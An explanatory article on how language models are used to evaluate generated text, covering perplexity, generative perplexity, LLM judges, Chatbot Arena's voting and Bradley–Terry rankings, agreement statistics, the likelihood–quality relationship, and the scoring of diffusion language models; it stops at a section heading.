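# Language models as judges of generated text, and how far they agree with human preferences

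## How generators are ranked and how a ranking is checked against people

Automatic evaluation of generated text means using one program to rate what another has written. A company might use it to learn which of two versions of a chatbot writes better, and a laboratory might use it to test a new way of training a translation system. People can make these judgments, but they are slow and expensive, so many developers use a language model, a program that predicts text. The model can either compute how probable the text is or follow an instruction such as "choose the better of these two answers" and return a verdict. Both methods produce a ranking of the systems, which developers usually trust because someone once compared it with people's opinions.

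A generator is the system that writes the text. It includes both the underlying model and the method of sampling words from it, because the same model can write dull or wild text depending on the method. A scorer is a language model that only computes how probable a text is. A judge is a language model instructed to grade a text or choose between two. An evaluator is a scorer, a judge or any other automatic metric.

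### Likelihood and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond, which is "so beautifully ...": "blue", "green" and "clear" are likely continuations, and "refrigerator" is not. The chain rule of probability, as Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025) explains, extends this from one token to a whole text. One multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

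$$p(x_1, x_2, x_3) = p(x_1)\; p(x_2 \mid x_1)\; p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)$$

Suppose the text so far is "The water is" and the continuation is "cold and clear". The model gives "cold" a probability of 0.1, then "and" 0.2, then "clear" 0.4. The product, 0.008, is the likelihood of the continuation. Such products quickly become tiny, so people add logarithms instead. Here the log-likelihood is −2.30 − 1.61 − 0.92 = −4.83, or −1.61 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average, $e^{1.61} = 5$. This corresponds, on average, to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens at each step. If "clear" were replaced by "refrigerator", with a probability of 0.0004, the perplexity would rise from 5 to 50.

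Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long texts from scoring worse than short ones just because of their length. It also means that two models' perplexities are comparable only if both models split the text into tokens the same way.

### Whose text, and whose probabilities

A perplexity needs a text and a model, and much confusion comes from leaving one of them unstated.

| Quantity | Who wrote the text | Which model supplies the probabilities | What a low value means |
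|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity | People | The generator | The generator predicts human text well |
| The generator's perplexity on its own output | The generator | The generator | The generator is sure of what it writes |
| Generative perplexity | The generator | A separate, fixed scorer | The scorer finds the output predictable |

Held-out perplexity is the traditional yardstick. Its name comes from the human text involved, which the developers held out of the training data. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split its logarithm into two parts. With $P$ for the distribution of human text, $G$ for the generator and $L$ for the number of tokens in a text,

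$$\log(\text{held-out perplexity}) = \frac{1}{L}\Big(H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, G)\Big)$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of human text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a reader who knew the true probability of every word. It is the same for every generator tested on the same text. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. So when two generators have different held-out perplexities on the same text, the one with the lower perplexity has probabilities closer to the true ones.

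A generator's probability for its own output shows only its confidence. That probability also depends on what counts as the generator. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so a system that uses it produces the same continuation every time. The system as a whole therefore gives that continuation a probability of 1, even where the underlying model's token probabilities multiply to 0.008. For this reason, Franca and Tong define $G$ over complete outputs, with the sampling method included.

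Generative perplexity brings in an outsider. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) gives the usual recipe: draw $N$ texts of $n$ tokens from the generator, have a fixed scorer $R$ (in that paper GPT-2 large, an old OpenAI model) compute the probability of every token, and combine the results as

$$\text{generative perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log R(x_{i,j} \mid x_{i,<j})\right)$$

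In its definition, *Open CDLM* (2026) warns that this number "is not the generating model's held-out perplexity". Researchers use it mostly for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once over repeated steps. Calculating the exact probability that such a model assigns to a finished text would require adding up all the routes by which the model could have produced it, and there are far too many. Researchers use this number instead, but a generator can lower it by writing more predictable or more repetitive text without writing better.

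### Asking a judge

A judge's prompt contains the criteria, the user's question and the text to evaluate. In single-answer grading, the judge grades one text at a time, perhaps from 1 to 10. Ten generators need only ten grades per question, but the grades do not separate the generators if the judge gives nearly every answer an 8. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two answers to the same question and picks one or declares a tie. This makes small differences easier to detect, but ten generators make 45 pairs, and the order of the two answers can change the verdict, so careful evaluators run each pair in both orders. Reference-guided judging adds a correct answer or a model translation to the prompt, and works with either grading or pairwise comparison. It helps most with mathematics and factual questions, where a judge may otherwise accept a well-written wrong answer.

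(A reward model does a similar job by other means. Developers train it on human preference data so that it gives each output a single number, usually with no explanation.)

The measured gap between two generators also depends on the questions they are asked, even with the same judge. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from an earlier GPT-4 and from Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. The earlier GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations.

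### Where human preferences come from

Human preference data record which of two outputs people chose, or the ratings they gave. Some come from paid raters, as in Anthropic's HH dataset, which has 338,704 conversations from only 143 people. Others come from experts, who are slower. To check public votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and look up the facts with a search engine. Each comparison took three to five minutes.

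The largest public source is Arena, a site that researchers at Berkeley opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking. By January 2024 about 90,000 unpaid voters had cast some 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the total at more than 82 million in mid-2026 (*$100M in eight months*).

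Arena filters these votes before it ranks the models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site removes some of the most frequently repeated prompts, which eliminates about 10% of votes, and discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%). Since September 2025 it has also removed voters whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. LMArena reported showing new models and top-voted models more than others, so some pairs are compared more often. The fitting procedure now gives less weight to these frequent match-ups.

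In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which it had been turning into comparisons between two randomly drawn models. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the one they had been chatting with. Arena now estimates both biases and subtracts them, because human votes need some of the same corrections as a judge's verdicts.

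Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may not resemble those asked in a hospital or a law firm. A sharper criticism comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which reports that developers with higher Arena scores also tended to have released more models on Arena and taken part in more battles. This may be because good developers release more models, and the paper grants that capability matters. But more exposure could also help a developer pick a variant that scored well by chance or tune a model to the questions that Arena's visitors ask.

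### From votes to a ranking

The obvious way to rank generators is by the share of comparisons each one wins, but that is unfair to a generator that mostly met strong opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, deals with this by giving each generator a score $\xi$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_j)}}$$

Only differences between scores matter, so one generator's score can be set to zero. A computer then searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The arithmetic is the same whether the votes come from people or from a judge.

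In an example with three generators, A, B and C, each pair receives 30 votes. A beats B 20 times and B beats C 20 times. The table shows the fitted probabilities for two possible results between A and C.

| Pair | Share of votes | Fitted, if A beats C 24 times out of 30 | Fitted, if A beats C 15 times out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| B over C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
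| A over C | 0.80 or 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

With 24 wins for A over C, the fit is perfect. The scores are 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. On the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, each step is about 120 points. Even if A and C had never been compared, the model would have predicted that A beats C 80% of the time, which makes it useful on a site with hundreds of language models. With 15 wins, no set of scores fits perfectly. People prefer A to B and B to C by two to one, but are evenly split between A and C, perhaps because C is good at something that A is bad at. The model still ranks A above B and B above C, but its probabilities for all three pairs are wrong.

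A ranking method must also decide how to count ties. Chatbot Arena's early method counted a tie as a win and a loss for each model, which pulls their scores together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. In three Arena datasets, where 30–40% of the votes were ties, they updated the ratings after each vote and predicted the next one. Ignoring ties in the updates improved the predictions by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the votes being predicted still included ties. Ties were 1.37 times as likely as usual on the easiest questions, while how close the two models' ratings were made almost no difference. So a tie often reflects an easy question and is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

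A ranking also needs error bars. In a fit to 213,576 votes, Chiang and colleagues ranked GPT-4 Turbo first with little doubt, but a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo could have been anywhere from 6th to 18th. Arena's public leaderboard now shows this range next to each score, according to its guide (Arena, 2026).

### Measuring agreement

One can check a judge against people verdict by verdict, or ranking against ranking.

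Verdict-level agreement is the share of items on which judge and human choose the same output. The trouble with it is that two evaluators can agree often by luck. Suppose that A is the stronger generator, that judge and human each choose it on 80 items out of 100, and that they agree on 80 items:

| | Human chooses A | Human chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge chooses A** | 70 | 10 |
| **Judge chooses B** | 10 | 10 |

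If the two had chosen independently, each favouring A 80% of the time, they would both have chosen A on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both B on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a chance agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the fraction of the remaining room that the judge actually fills:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A judge that always chose A would also agree with this human on 80% of items, but its kappa would be 0.

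Chiang and colleagues took 160 Arena battles between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13b. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 81.2% of them, a GPT-4 judge preferred it in 78.8%, and the two agreed on 75.6%. If we treat every verdict as a choice of A or B, chance alone would produce about 68% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.24, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 75.6% suggests.

System-level agreement measures how closely the judge's whole ranking of generators matches the human one, usually with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's tau is the number of generator pairs that the two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho uses the difference $d$ between each generator's two ranks: $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$ for $n$ generators without ties.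 If a judge swaps the middle two of four generators, five of the six pairs still match the human order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, while rho is 0.8. If it moves the best generator to last place and keeps the others in order, tau is 0 and rho is −0.2, because squaring the differences gives large moves extra weight.

A judge that often disagrees with people on individual items can still rank generators correctly, and one that rarely disagrees can rank them wrongly. Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B on 70% of items, and a judge copies the human verdict half the time and tosses a coin otherwise. The judge agrees with people on only 75% of items, but it still gives A about 60% of the wins, and over a thousand items it will almost certainly rank A first. Now suppose people prefer A on only 52% of items, and a judge copies their verdicts except on 6% of items, where people chose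 A but the judge picks B's longer answer. This judge agrees with people on 94% of items but ranks B first, because A wins only 46%. Averaging over many items reduces the effect of random errors, but not of errors that all favor the same generator.

### Two kinds of false negative

When an evaluator judges a single output, a false negative is a text that people find good but the evaluator rejects. When it compares generators, a false negative is a real improvement from one generator to another that the evaluator fails to detect.

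| | Evaluator accepts the output, or reports an improvement | Evaluator rejects the output, or reports no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **People find the output good, or the new generator is better** | True positive | **False negative** |
| **People find the output poor, or the new generator is no better** | False positive | True negative |

The false-negative rate is the share of outputs people consider excellent that the judge rejects. High overall agreement can hide a high false-negative rate. If people consider 20 of 1,000 outputs excellent, a judge that rejects all 1,000 agrees with them 98% of the time but has a false-negative rate of 100%.

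A test can also miss an improvement because it has too few items. If people prefer a new generator on 52% of items, a test with 200 items has a margin of error of about seven percentage points and will usually fail to detect the improvement, even if the judge matches human preferences perfectly. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 2,400 items. Before blaming a judge for missing a small improvement, it is worth checking whether human votes on the same items would have detected it.

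### How far people agree with one another

People disagree with each other, which limits how often a judge can agree with them on individual verdicts. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A on some item and 30% prefer B. A judge does best by choosing A, which agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other by choosing the majority's answer, and this does not make it better at judging text than they are.

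Disagreements have different causes, however. The two experts recruited by Chiang and colleagues agreed with each other on 79.4% or 89.8% of battles, depending on the pair of models. They differed mostly on questions that had no right answer, where either choice was defensible. Voters agreed with the experts somewhat less, and the researchers attributed most of that gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. A judge that correctly catches an error the voters missed will therefore have a lower rate of agreement with them.

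## Chatbots and story continuations: when likelihood follows human ratings and when it does not

In early 2020, held-out perplexity looked like a good substitute for human ratings of chatbots. The main evidence came from Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) tested whether the versions of Meena that best predicted people's replies also gave the best replies.

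### Meena: ratings that follow perplexity

Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense in the conversation and, if so, whether it was specific to that conversation. If someone writes "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would suit dozens of other remarks. A reply about Roger Federer is specific. A chatbot's sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the average of the percentages of its replies judged sensible and specific. Without the second question, a bot could score well by being vague. The researchers built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers found 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its SSA was only 35%, against 51% for DialoGPT.

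The researchers collected ratings in two ways. Each version of Meena replied to the same 1,477 short conversations, and five workers labelled every reply. Workers also chatted freely with each version, in 100 conversations of 14 to 28 turns. A linear fit to perplexity explained 94% of the variation in SSA between versions in the fixed conversations (R² = 0.94) and 93% in free chat. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, scored 72% in free chat, compared with 86% for people talking to each other.

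Workers agreed only 76% of the time about sensibleness and 66% about specificity. But each version's score averages hundreds or thousands of labels, so most of this noise cancels out. When the researchers evaluated the best version seven times in each setting, with new replies each time, the standard deviation of its score was one or two points.

The versions had a lot in common, which helps to explain the close match. They differed in their number of layers, length of training and some details of their architecture, but they all learned from the same conversations and chose replies by drawing 20 candidates at random and keeping the most probable one. None was trained on people's preferences. The versions therefore varied mainly in how well they had learned to imitate the same people, which is what held-out perplexity measures. Imitation also tended to earn higher ratings, since SSA closely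 matched workers' direct judgments of whether a reply looked human across different chatbots (R² = 0.96).

Changing how the chatbot picks its words is enough to break the match between perplexity and human ratings. Adiwardana and colleagues computed held-out perplexity from the model's own probabilities, so it stays at 10.2 however the words are picked. But SSA rose from 72% to 74% when they restricted each choice to the 40 most likely tokens and adjusted the randomness, and then to 79% when they added a rule against repeating earlier turns. (A filter for offensive replies was also running.) These changes closed half of the gap between Meena and people.

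### InstructGPT: a smaller model that people prefer

Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported a much larger gap between likelihood and human ratings. They started from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with up to 175 billion parameters that had learned to predict internet text, and trained it on human judgments in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, some from OpenAI's customers and many that the contractors had made up, and the model learned to imitate these answers. Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers written by models, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to adjust the model so that its answers earned high scores from the reward model. OpenAI called the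 result InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Raters who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT about as often. Larger versions of GPT-3 predict held-out internet text better than smaller ones, so a ranking by perplexity on such text would almost certainly have put the original GPT-3 above the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

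The first training step gives cleaner evidence, because only the amount of training changed. After one pass through the contractors' answers, the model began to do worse at predicting answers it had not seen. OpenAI trained it for 16 passes anyway, because further training raised both the reward model's scores and the human ratings. A likely reason for this mismatch is that the extra passes made the model overconfident about particular wordings. Such overconfidence greatly raises held-out perplexity when a contractor worded an answer differently, but a reader sees only the answer the model wrote.

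### Why training on preferences breaks the link

In the last step of InstructGPT's training, the quantity to maximise was

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the same model before this step. The term with $\beta$ penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The term with $\gamma$ is the log-likelihood of ordinary text $z$ from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI added it because the model had got worse at some standard language tests. It reversed much of that decline but made little difference to the contractors' preferences, so how well the model predicted ordinary text had become largely separate from how much readers liked its answers.

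Without the $\gamma$ term, the best possible model has a simple form, which Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, use as their starting point. If the original model gives a text the probability $p(y)$, the ideal tuned model gives it

$$p_+(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get wine out of a carpet?" On a web page, a second question might well follow, so the original model gives "And what about coffee?" a probability of 0.02 and a clear set of instructions only 0.001. If $r/\beta$ is 0 for the second question and 5 for the instructions, training multiplies their probabilities by 1 and by about 148, before the division by $Z$. The original model favoured the question by 20 to 1. The tuned model favours the instructions by about 7 to 1.

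Web pages still contain the second question as often as before, so the tuned model predicts them less well. The formula for held-out perplexity implies the same thing. If a model matched human text perfectly, its perplexity would be at the minimum, and any change to its predictions would raise its perplexity, however much readers liked the result. Real models are not perfect, but their original training has moved them towards that minimum. Preference training moves them in a different direction, unless readers like texts in proportion to how often people write them.

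Tan and colleagues also derive a trade-off within the output of a tuned model. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

$$\log p_+(y) = \log p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

The average of the left-hand side hardly varies from one large sample of the tuned model's texts to another, just as the share of heads hardly varies between long series of coin tosses. So if one large sample has a higher average reward than another, it must have a lower average log-likelihood under the original model. A test of this used 50,000 answers from a tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, generated with 25 sampling settings and resampled into large collections. The correlation between average log-likelihood and average reward was −0.93 across collections, but the rank correlation between log-likelihood and reward across individual texts was +0.38.

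The same reward model used to tune the generator also scored the answers, and nobody read them, so the experiment is better evidence for the algebra than for what people like. Still, the more probable of two individual texts tended to get the higher reward, even in a tuned model. Researchers had already found where this tendency stops in untuned models.

### Probable continuations that repeat themselves

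Those experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and most of them used GPT-2, an OpenAI model that wrote far worse than today's chatbots. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the opening words of web pages, producing 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method of choosing words. They computed the probability GPT-2 assigned to each continuation and counted how many ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

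Greedy decoding extends a single text, while beam search extends several promising partial texts in parallel, which usually leads to a more probable result. Plain sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, and top-*k* sampling draws only from the *k* most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95. This set is larger when more words could plausibly come next. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens.

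| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Ends in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% | – |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.5 | 28.9% | – |
| Top-40 sampling, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% | 0.08 |
| Top-40 sampling | 6.9 | 0.8% | 0.19 |
| **Written by people** | **12.4** | **0.3%** | – |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% | 0.97 |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% | 0.67 |

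The most probable continuations were the worst because they repeated themselves. Asked to continue a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 with beam search named the same Mexican university over and over. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so the loop continues. Plain sampling avoided these loops but sometimes drew very unlikely tokens and produced nonsense. *Mirostat* (2020) later found that the amount of repetition depended on how probable the generated text was, and hardly at all on the sampling method.

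The last column is HUSE, where higher is better. For each method, people rated how typical 200 texts seemed, with 20 ratings per text. A classifier then tried to tell machine text from human text using those ratings and the text's probability. The score is high when the classifier fails, so it only partly measures what readers like, and a pleasant text can still lower the score by being too probable. The researchers had to mix some unrestricted sampling into the top-*k* and nucleus texts because the score is close to zero for any method that completely rules out most tokens.

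A more thorough search for probable text than beam search would lead further away from human writing, because the human continuations were much less probable per token than the ones beam search found. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious, so they seldom choose the most predictable word many times in a row. If so, a larger model trained in the same way would have the same problem.

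### Ratings that rise with likelihood, then fall

Loops are an extreme case. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had 146 crowd workers rate 100 GPT-2 continuations, covering a wide range of likelihoods, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a decline they called the "likelihood trap". The continuations were 30 tokens long, so the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

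Their examples show both ends of the curve. The perplexities here assume 30 tokens.

| Opening | Log-likelihood | Perplexity | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report on the Atlanta Falcons | −14 | 1.6 | Copies the opening |
| | −74 | 12 | Sensible sports writing |
| A complaint about a phone menu | −23 | 2.2 | Copies the opening |
| | −86 | 18 | A sensible complaint |
| | −229 | about 2,000 | Strings of names and stray letters |

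With plain sampling, fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's continuations were beyond the turning point, the likelihood above which human ratings fall. A system passes that point by searching for probable text. The same pattern appeared on a small scale with the chatbot Meena. Choosing the most probable of 20 candidate replies raised its SSA (sensibleness and specificity average) by about ten points over a single random reply, but choosing from 400 made the replies less sensible.

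The curve is based on 100 texts from one model, and each plotted point averages five of them, so the exact position of its peak is not very reliable. The right cutoff also seems to depend on the prompt. A cutoff of −58 excluded almost none of the continuations for some openings and nearly half for others.

To use the rising part of the curve, Zhang and colleagues then designed a method that favours probable texts but discards any beyond the turning point. In a study with more than 38,000 paired ratings, it did worse than all the ordinary sampling methods they compared it with. In a separate test, raters compared pairs of continuations with equal likelihoods and clearly preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those from plain sampling. Two texts can therefore have the same total likelihood and differ in quality, perhaps because one is evenly predictable while the other mixes very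 likely words with very unlikely ones.

Bad text can get a high probability partly because of how models are trained. Training severely penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that a person wrote. It has much less effect on the probability of text that nobody wrote, because such text never appears in the training data. Good text therefore tends to get a high probability, but bad text can get one too.

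### How much information good text carries

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed a more general explanation. In information theory, the information in a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a predictable text carries little and a surprising one carries a lot. Entropy is the average amount:

$$I(y) = -\log p(y), \qquad H(p) = \sum_y p(y)\, I(y)$$

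Their hypothesis is that text which seems human usually carries an amount of information close to the entropy of human language:

$$H(p) - \varepsilon \;\le\; I(y) \;\le\; H(p) + \varepsilon$$

Text that carries too little information is dull, and text that carries too much is hard to follow. A biased coin shows why the most probable outcome can look wrong. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a trick. People expect about 60 heads and 40 tails, even though each particular sequence with that mix is less probable.

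The true distribution $p$ is unknown, so Meister and colleagues used a language model $q$ in its place. They trained a version of GPT-2 to write stories and BART to summarise news, and generated texts with methods ranging from greedy decoding to plain sampling. For each task and method, five people rated 200 texts from 0 to 7 on two criteria, which for stories were fluency and naturalness. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt by averaging the information content of 100 texts sampled from the model.

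For the stories, the human-written text and the three best-rated machine texts for each prompt were within one standard deviation of the entropy significantly more often than random samples from the model (at the 1% level). Texts inside this interval also had higher average ratings than those outside it (p < 0.001), and the worst-rated texts mostly carried too little information.

The test covered only English. Nearly all the methods favour probable text, so fewer than 5% of the rated texts carried more information than the interval's upper limit. The result is therefore good evidence that overly predictable text gets poor ratings, but very little evidence about ratings of overly surprising text.

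Carrying the right amount of information is also not enough to make a text good. Random samples from a model carry, on average, the model's entropy, yet plain sampling got the lowest ratings in the large comparison by Zhang and colleagues. One reason is that a model's entropy can differ from that of human language, so a text can match the model and still be too surprising for a reader. In the GPT-2 experiments of Holtzman and colleagues, the perplexities imply about 3.1 units of information per token for plain samples and 2.5 for human text. The model's entropy was closer to that of human text in the story model of Meister and colleagues.

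### Length, repetition and punctuation

A text's perplexity depends partly on things that have little to do with quality, such as its length. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. Although the passages should be similar in quality, most of those under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and longer ones scored much lower. One sentence about the emperor Nero had a perplexity of 77 and the next had 188, but the two together had 61, probably because the first sentence helps a model predict the second.

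Repetition had an even larger effect. The original passages had an average perplexity of 412. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage once, the average fell to 36, and with twelve repetitions it fell to 4.8. A few extreme passages inflate the first average, but the individual passages show the same pattern. Perplexity rose, as it should have, in only 2.4% of them after one repetition and in none after three. Some of the fall may come from the added length. In a slightly larger set of passages, removing just the final punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169 to 280. The researchers collected no human ratings and relied on their own judgment that a missing full stop hardly matters to a reader, which seems safe.

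These distortions did not affect the Meena result, because every version of Meena predicted the same human replies. They matter when the texts being scored differ, such as when a fixed scorer rates each generator's own output, which is how diffusion language models are usually evaluated.

In that setting, likelihood has a flaw even if the scorer is perfect. Li, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation*, prove that the generator with the best average log-likelihood is one that writes only the most probable text. Suppose there are three possible texts, which people write 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A generator that copies these frequencies exactly has an average log-likelihood of −1.03. One that always writes the first text gets −0.69, which is better. With $P$ for human text and $Q$ for the generator,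 adding the generator's entropy corrects this:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[\log P(y)] + H(Q) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

The faithful generator has an entropy of 1.03, which brings its total to 0, the highest possible. The repetitive generator has an entropy of 0, so its total stays at −0.69.

### Newer models

By 2025, practitioners' advice had turned against perplexity. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) argues, without new human ratings, that it is at best "a very loose predictor of practical performance", since a model can give a high probability to a fluent answer that is nonsense. Experiments by Franca and Tong (2026) give some support, though for small research models and not for chatbots. In one of their comparisons, the generator with the second-best generative perplexity came last with a model judge.

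Likelihood is still related to what people like. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes a model's own writing more predictable. It also cites earlier research that traced part of this effect to human preference data, in which people favoured familiar text. So preference training can make a model worse at predicting what people write (higher perplexity) while making its own answers easier to predict (lower perplexity).

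Accuracy and length are better documented influences on people's choices among current models. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (November 2026) fitted a statistical model to people's choices between the answers of about a hundred language models. It did not test perplexity. Judged accuracy had the largest effect. When answers were otherwise alike, a typical user chose one that scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy over one that scored 3 about 73% of the time, but chose a perfect answer over a 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity, at least up to about 100 tokens, so a test of perplexity on today's chatbots would have to hold length constant. Otherwise, a preference for longer answers could look like an effect of perplexity.

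## Diffusion language models ranked by generative perplexity

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model instead starts with a text full of blanks or random tokens and revises many positions at once, so it can finish a text in fewer steps than the text has tokens. The probability of a finished text is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes to it, and there are too many routes to add up. Even a model that filled one blank per step could complete a four-token text in 24 orders, and for 1,024 tokens the number of orders has more than 2,600 digits. Some diffusion models revise lists of numbers and turn them into tokens at the end, and for these the sum becomes an equally hard integral.

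Researchers can compute an upper limit on a diffusion language model's held-out perplexity, but the limit is looser for some models than for others. *Open CDLM* reduced the noise assumed in the calculation for one diffusion model, LangFlow, by 1%, and the limit rose from 34.7 to 37.4 even though the model was unchanged. So a diffusion model with a lower limit than another may still have a higher true perplexity.

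Most papers therefore score the text a model generates. According to *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026), the usual test uses models of about 150 million parameters, because they fit a university budget, and trains them on OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. OpenWebText imitates the unpublished dataset that GPT-2 was trained on, so GPT-2 large is a reasonable scorer for such text. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots*, a typical example, compares models by the generative perplexity of 256 texts from each, alongside a measure of how varied the words are.

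### Why a single repeated text gets the best score

Franca and Tong split the logarithm of generative perplexity into two parts, as they did for held-out perplexity. With $G$ for the generator, $R$ for the scorer and $L$ for the number of tokens,

$$\log(\text{generative perplexity}) = \frac{1}{L}\Big(H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, R)\Big)$$

In generative perplexity, the first term is the generator's own entropy, whereas in held-out perplexity it is the entropy of human text, which is the same for every generator. A generator can therefore improve its generative perplexity either by matching the scorer's distribution more closely or by producing less varied text.

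Suppose only three texts are possible, each one token long, and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the same as people do.

| How often the generator writes each text | Entropy | Divergence | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.04 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 2.38 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.00 |

As in the earlier example from Li and colleagues, a generator that repeats one text scores better than one that matches human frequencies exactly, because entropy falls by more than divergence rises. The divergence term does little to prevent this, since it averages over the texts the generator writes and so doesn't penalize it for texts it never writes. Held-out perplexity averages over human texts, so it would be infinite for a generator that could not produce one of them.

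Ranking models by how close their perplexity is to that of human text, instead of by how low it is, can still reward bad text. To show this, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, built a generator that writes the first 15% of each text at random and then picks tokens that bring the perplexity of the whole text as close as possible to that of human text. It came within 0.05 of the target, while GPT-2 with nucleus sampling missed by 1.5.

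### Four generators that learned nothing

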